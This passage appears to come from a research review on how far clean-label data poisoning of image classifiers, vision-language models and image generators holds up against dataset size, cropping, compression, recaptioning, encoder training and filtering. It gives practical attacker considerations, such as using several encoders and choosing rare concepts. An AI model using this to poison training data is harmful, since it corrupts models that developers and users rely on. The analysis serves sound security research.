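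In tests on classifiers, success seems to depend more on the share of training pictures that are poisoned than on the number. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, 250 feature-matched poisons succeeded 93% of the time among 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures but only 14% of the time among 25,000. When the share was fixed at 1%, success showed no steady trend as the dataset and the number of poisons grew. But a tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures belong to the target's class, so the larger datasets also contained more clean pictures of the target concept. The results don't show whether adding unrelated pictures would also make the poisons less effective.

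There is little evidence from vision-language models. Jian and Yang used poison shares of 1% to 8% and did not vary the size of the clean set. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) tested larger training sets, but its aim was to make models reveal private training data. With 100 poisons for each of 100 targets in a set of 200,000 examples, the extraction rate on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 rose from 1–7% to 98%. Each target's poisons made up only 0.05% of the data, but the poisons for all targets made up 5% and may have reinforced one another.

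The number of poisons an attacker can place depends on how developers collect data. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the sources of the first 100 results. The most common source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 images, so an attacker with one website would control few of the results. An attacker who publishes a whole dataset and persuades developers to use it avoids this limit.

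### Cropping, compression and new captions

Xu and colleagues randomly resized and cropped the poisoned images while training LLaVA-1.5 on them. The attack still worked on all four tasks, and it worked better when they used the same augmentation to make the poisons. JPEG compression before training weakened the attack more, and it worked on only three of the four tasks. Simulating compression while making the poisons improved most of the results.

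The attacks on classifiers were less robust. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that normalization, augmentation and the usual training algorithm together cut the success rate of feature matching from 92% to 51% and that of the polytope attack from 88% to 12%. But they applied these changes when they first trained the networks, while LLaVA-1.5 kept the same frozen encoder throughout.

Jian and Yang ran similar tests on Qwen3-VL-2B. After resizing or cropping, the Trump poisons succeeded about 90% of the time at a 3% poison rate, and the traffic-light poisons did about as well at 4%. After JPEG compression, the Trump attack was still strong at moderate poison rates, the traffic-light attack needed more poisons, and the car attack stayed weak even at high rates.

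In all these experiments, the poisons were made using the victim model or just its encoder. Neither team compressed or cropped poisons and then trained a different model on them. Miao and colleagues also report that their protected photographs withstand common image processing, but they too made them separately for each model.

Some of the effect that a poison would lose to compression might already be lost in transfer. JPEG mostly removes fine detail, so if a second encoder responds mainly to the coarser alterations, compression may not weaken a transferred poison much further. If transfer depends on fine detail, compression could remove the small effect that remains. Jian and Yang's Trump poisons were already weak after transfer, so even a moderate further loss would matter.

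Developers may also replace captions with ones generated by a captioning model. When Shan and colleagues tried this with BLIP, the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points, because BLIP still recognized the dog in the doctored photograph and mentioned it in the caption.

By the same reasoning, a captioning model that isn't fooled by the alteration in the Trump attack will recognize Biden and write a caption that suits the attacker. A model with the same encoder as the victim may see Trump and write "Donald Trump", which would remove the false association. The best defence against a feature-matched poison may therefore be to write captions with a model that the poison fools. This is a prediction from how the attack works, and Xu and colleagues didn't test it.

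### Victims that train their encoders

Shafahi and colleagues found that feature matching became much harder when every layer of the classifier could adapt, and the polytope attack has the same weakness. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, the polytope attack almost never succeeded under full training if the attacker surrounded the target only in the last layer's features. Surrounding the target at several layers raised success above 60% on most victim models whose designs the attacker had used, but the attack still transferred poorly to the GoogLeNet design.

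Gradient alignment may hold up better. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested one such attack, Witches' Brew, on victim models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images. The attacker had a ResNet-18 network.

| Attack | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Witches' Brew | 45% | 25% | 8% |

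Witches' Brew doesn't always have the advantage. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, it succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 44% for Bullseye Polytope. Still, aligning gradients makes sense when every layer trains, because the attacker can include all the layers in the calculation. Jian and Yang use the same principle, but their victims' encoders probably stayed fixed, so their results don't test whether it helps when every layer trains.

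Developers differ in whether they freeze the image encoder during training. The Qwen team trained every part of Qwen3-VL after an initial stage, so the encoder would have been changing while the model trained on any poisoned images in that data. LLaVA-1.5's standard instruction tuning keeps the encoder frozen, and someone who later adapts a finished model like Qwen3-VL may train only the language model. The same poison could therefore fail during a developer's original training but work when a customer fine-tunes the released model.

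Poisons that work may also fade as a model trains on more clean data. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 examples and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time, although 200,000 examples is a small amount of training for a large developer.

### Closed commercial models

Xu and colleagues, Jian and Yang, and Shan and colleagues all used open models as victims, so their experiments don't show what would happen if a company such as OpenAI or Google trained a commercial model on poisoned images. Outside researchers can't repeat that training, and publishing poisons in the hope that a company collects them would be uncontrolled and irresponsible.

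*Grounding-Driven Attack* provides the closest evidence. Its images, made using CLIP encoders, misled commercial models that were already trained. Poisoned images would also have to pass the company's filters and affect a model that may have been trained on many clean pictures of the attacked concept.

If a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own pictures, researchers could run a safer test by fine-tuning one private copy on doctored pictures of a harmless object and another on the unaltered originals. This would test whether the poison transfers to an unknown encoder, but not whether it survives the company's own data collection and full training.

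### How practical the threat is

Many people who fine-tune open models keep a public encoder frozen, so an attacker who targets them may not need transfer. The required dose is also more realistic for fine-tuning, since the training set may hold only a few thousand examples. Filtering is unlikely to catch the poisons. Jian and Yang tried three methods that look for images with unusual CLIP features. When the methods flagged a tenth of the data, the best one caught 12.9% of the poisons, barely more than the 10% expected from random selection.

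An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can compute poisons on several encoders at once and choose a concept that rarely appears in clean data. The classifier results suggest that using several encoders can help greatly, and the image-generator results suggest the same for choosing a rare concept. Many people are also willing to publish altered pictures. Shan and colleagues released their method as an app for artists who want to deter companies from training on their work without permission, and it had 250,000 downloads in five days.

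The argument that the threat is overstated is much stronger for large developers. Their datasets are far bigger than those in the experiments, they may train the encoder, and they process images in ways the attacker doesn't know. Each of these conditions can weaken a poison, and the published tests on vision-language models don't combine them. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested classifier attacks that had looked similarly alarming and found that most single-source attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time on unfamiliar networks.

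Large datasets may protect developers less than expected, because an attacker may only have to outweigh the clean examples of one rare concept. Training the encoder probably protects better against feature matching, but it is less certain to stop gradient alignment.
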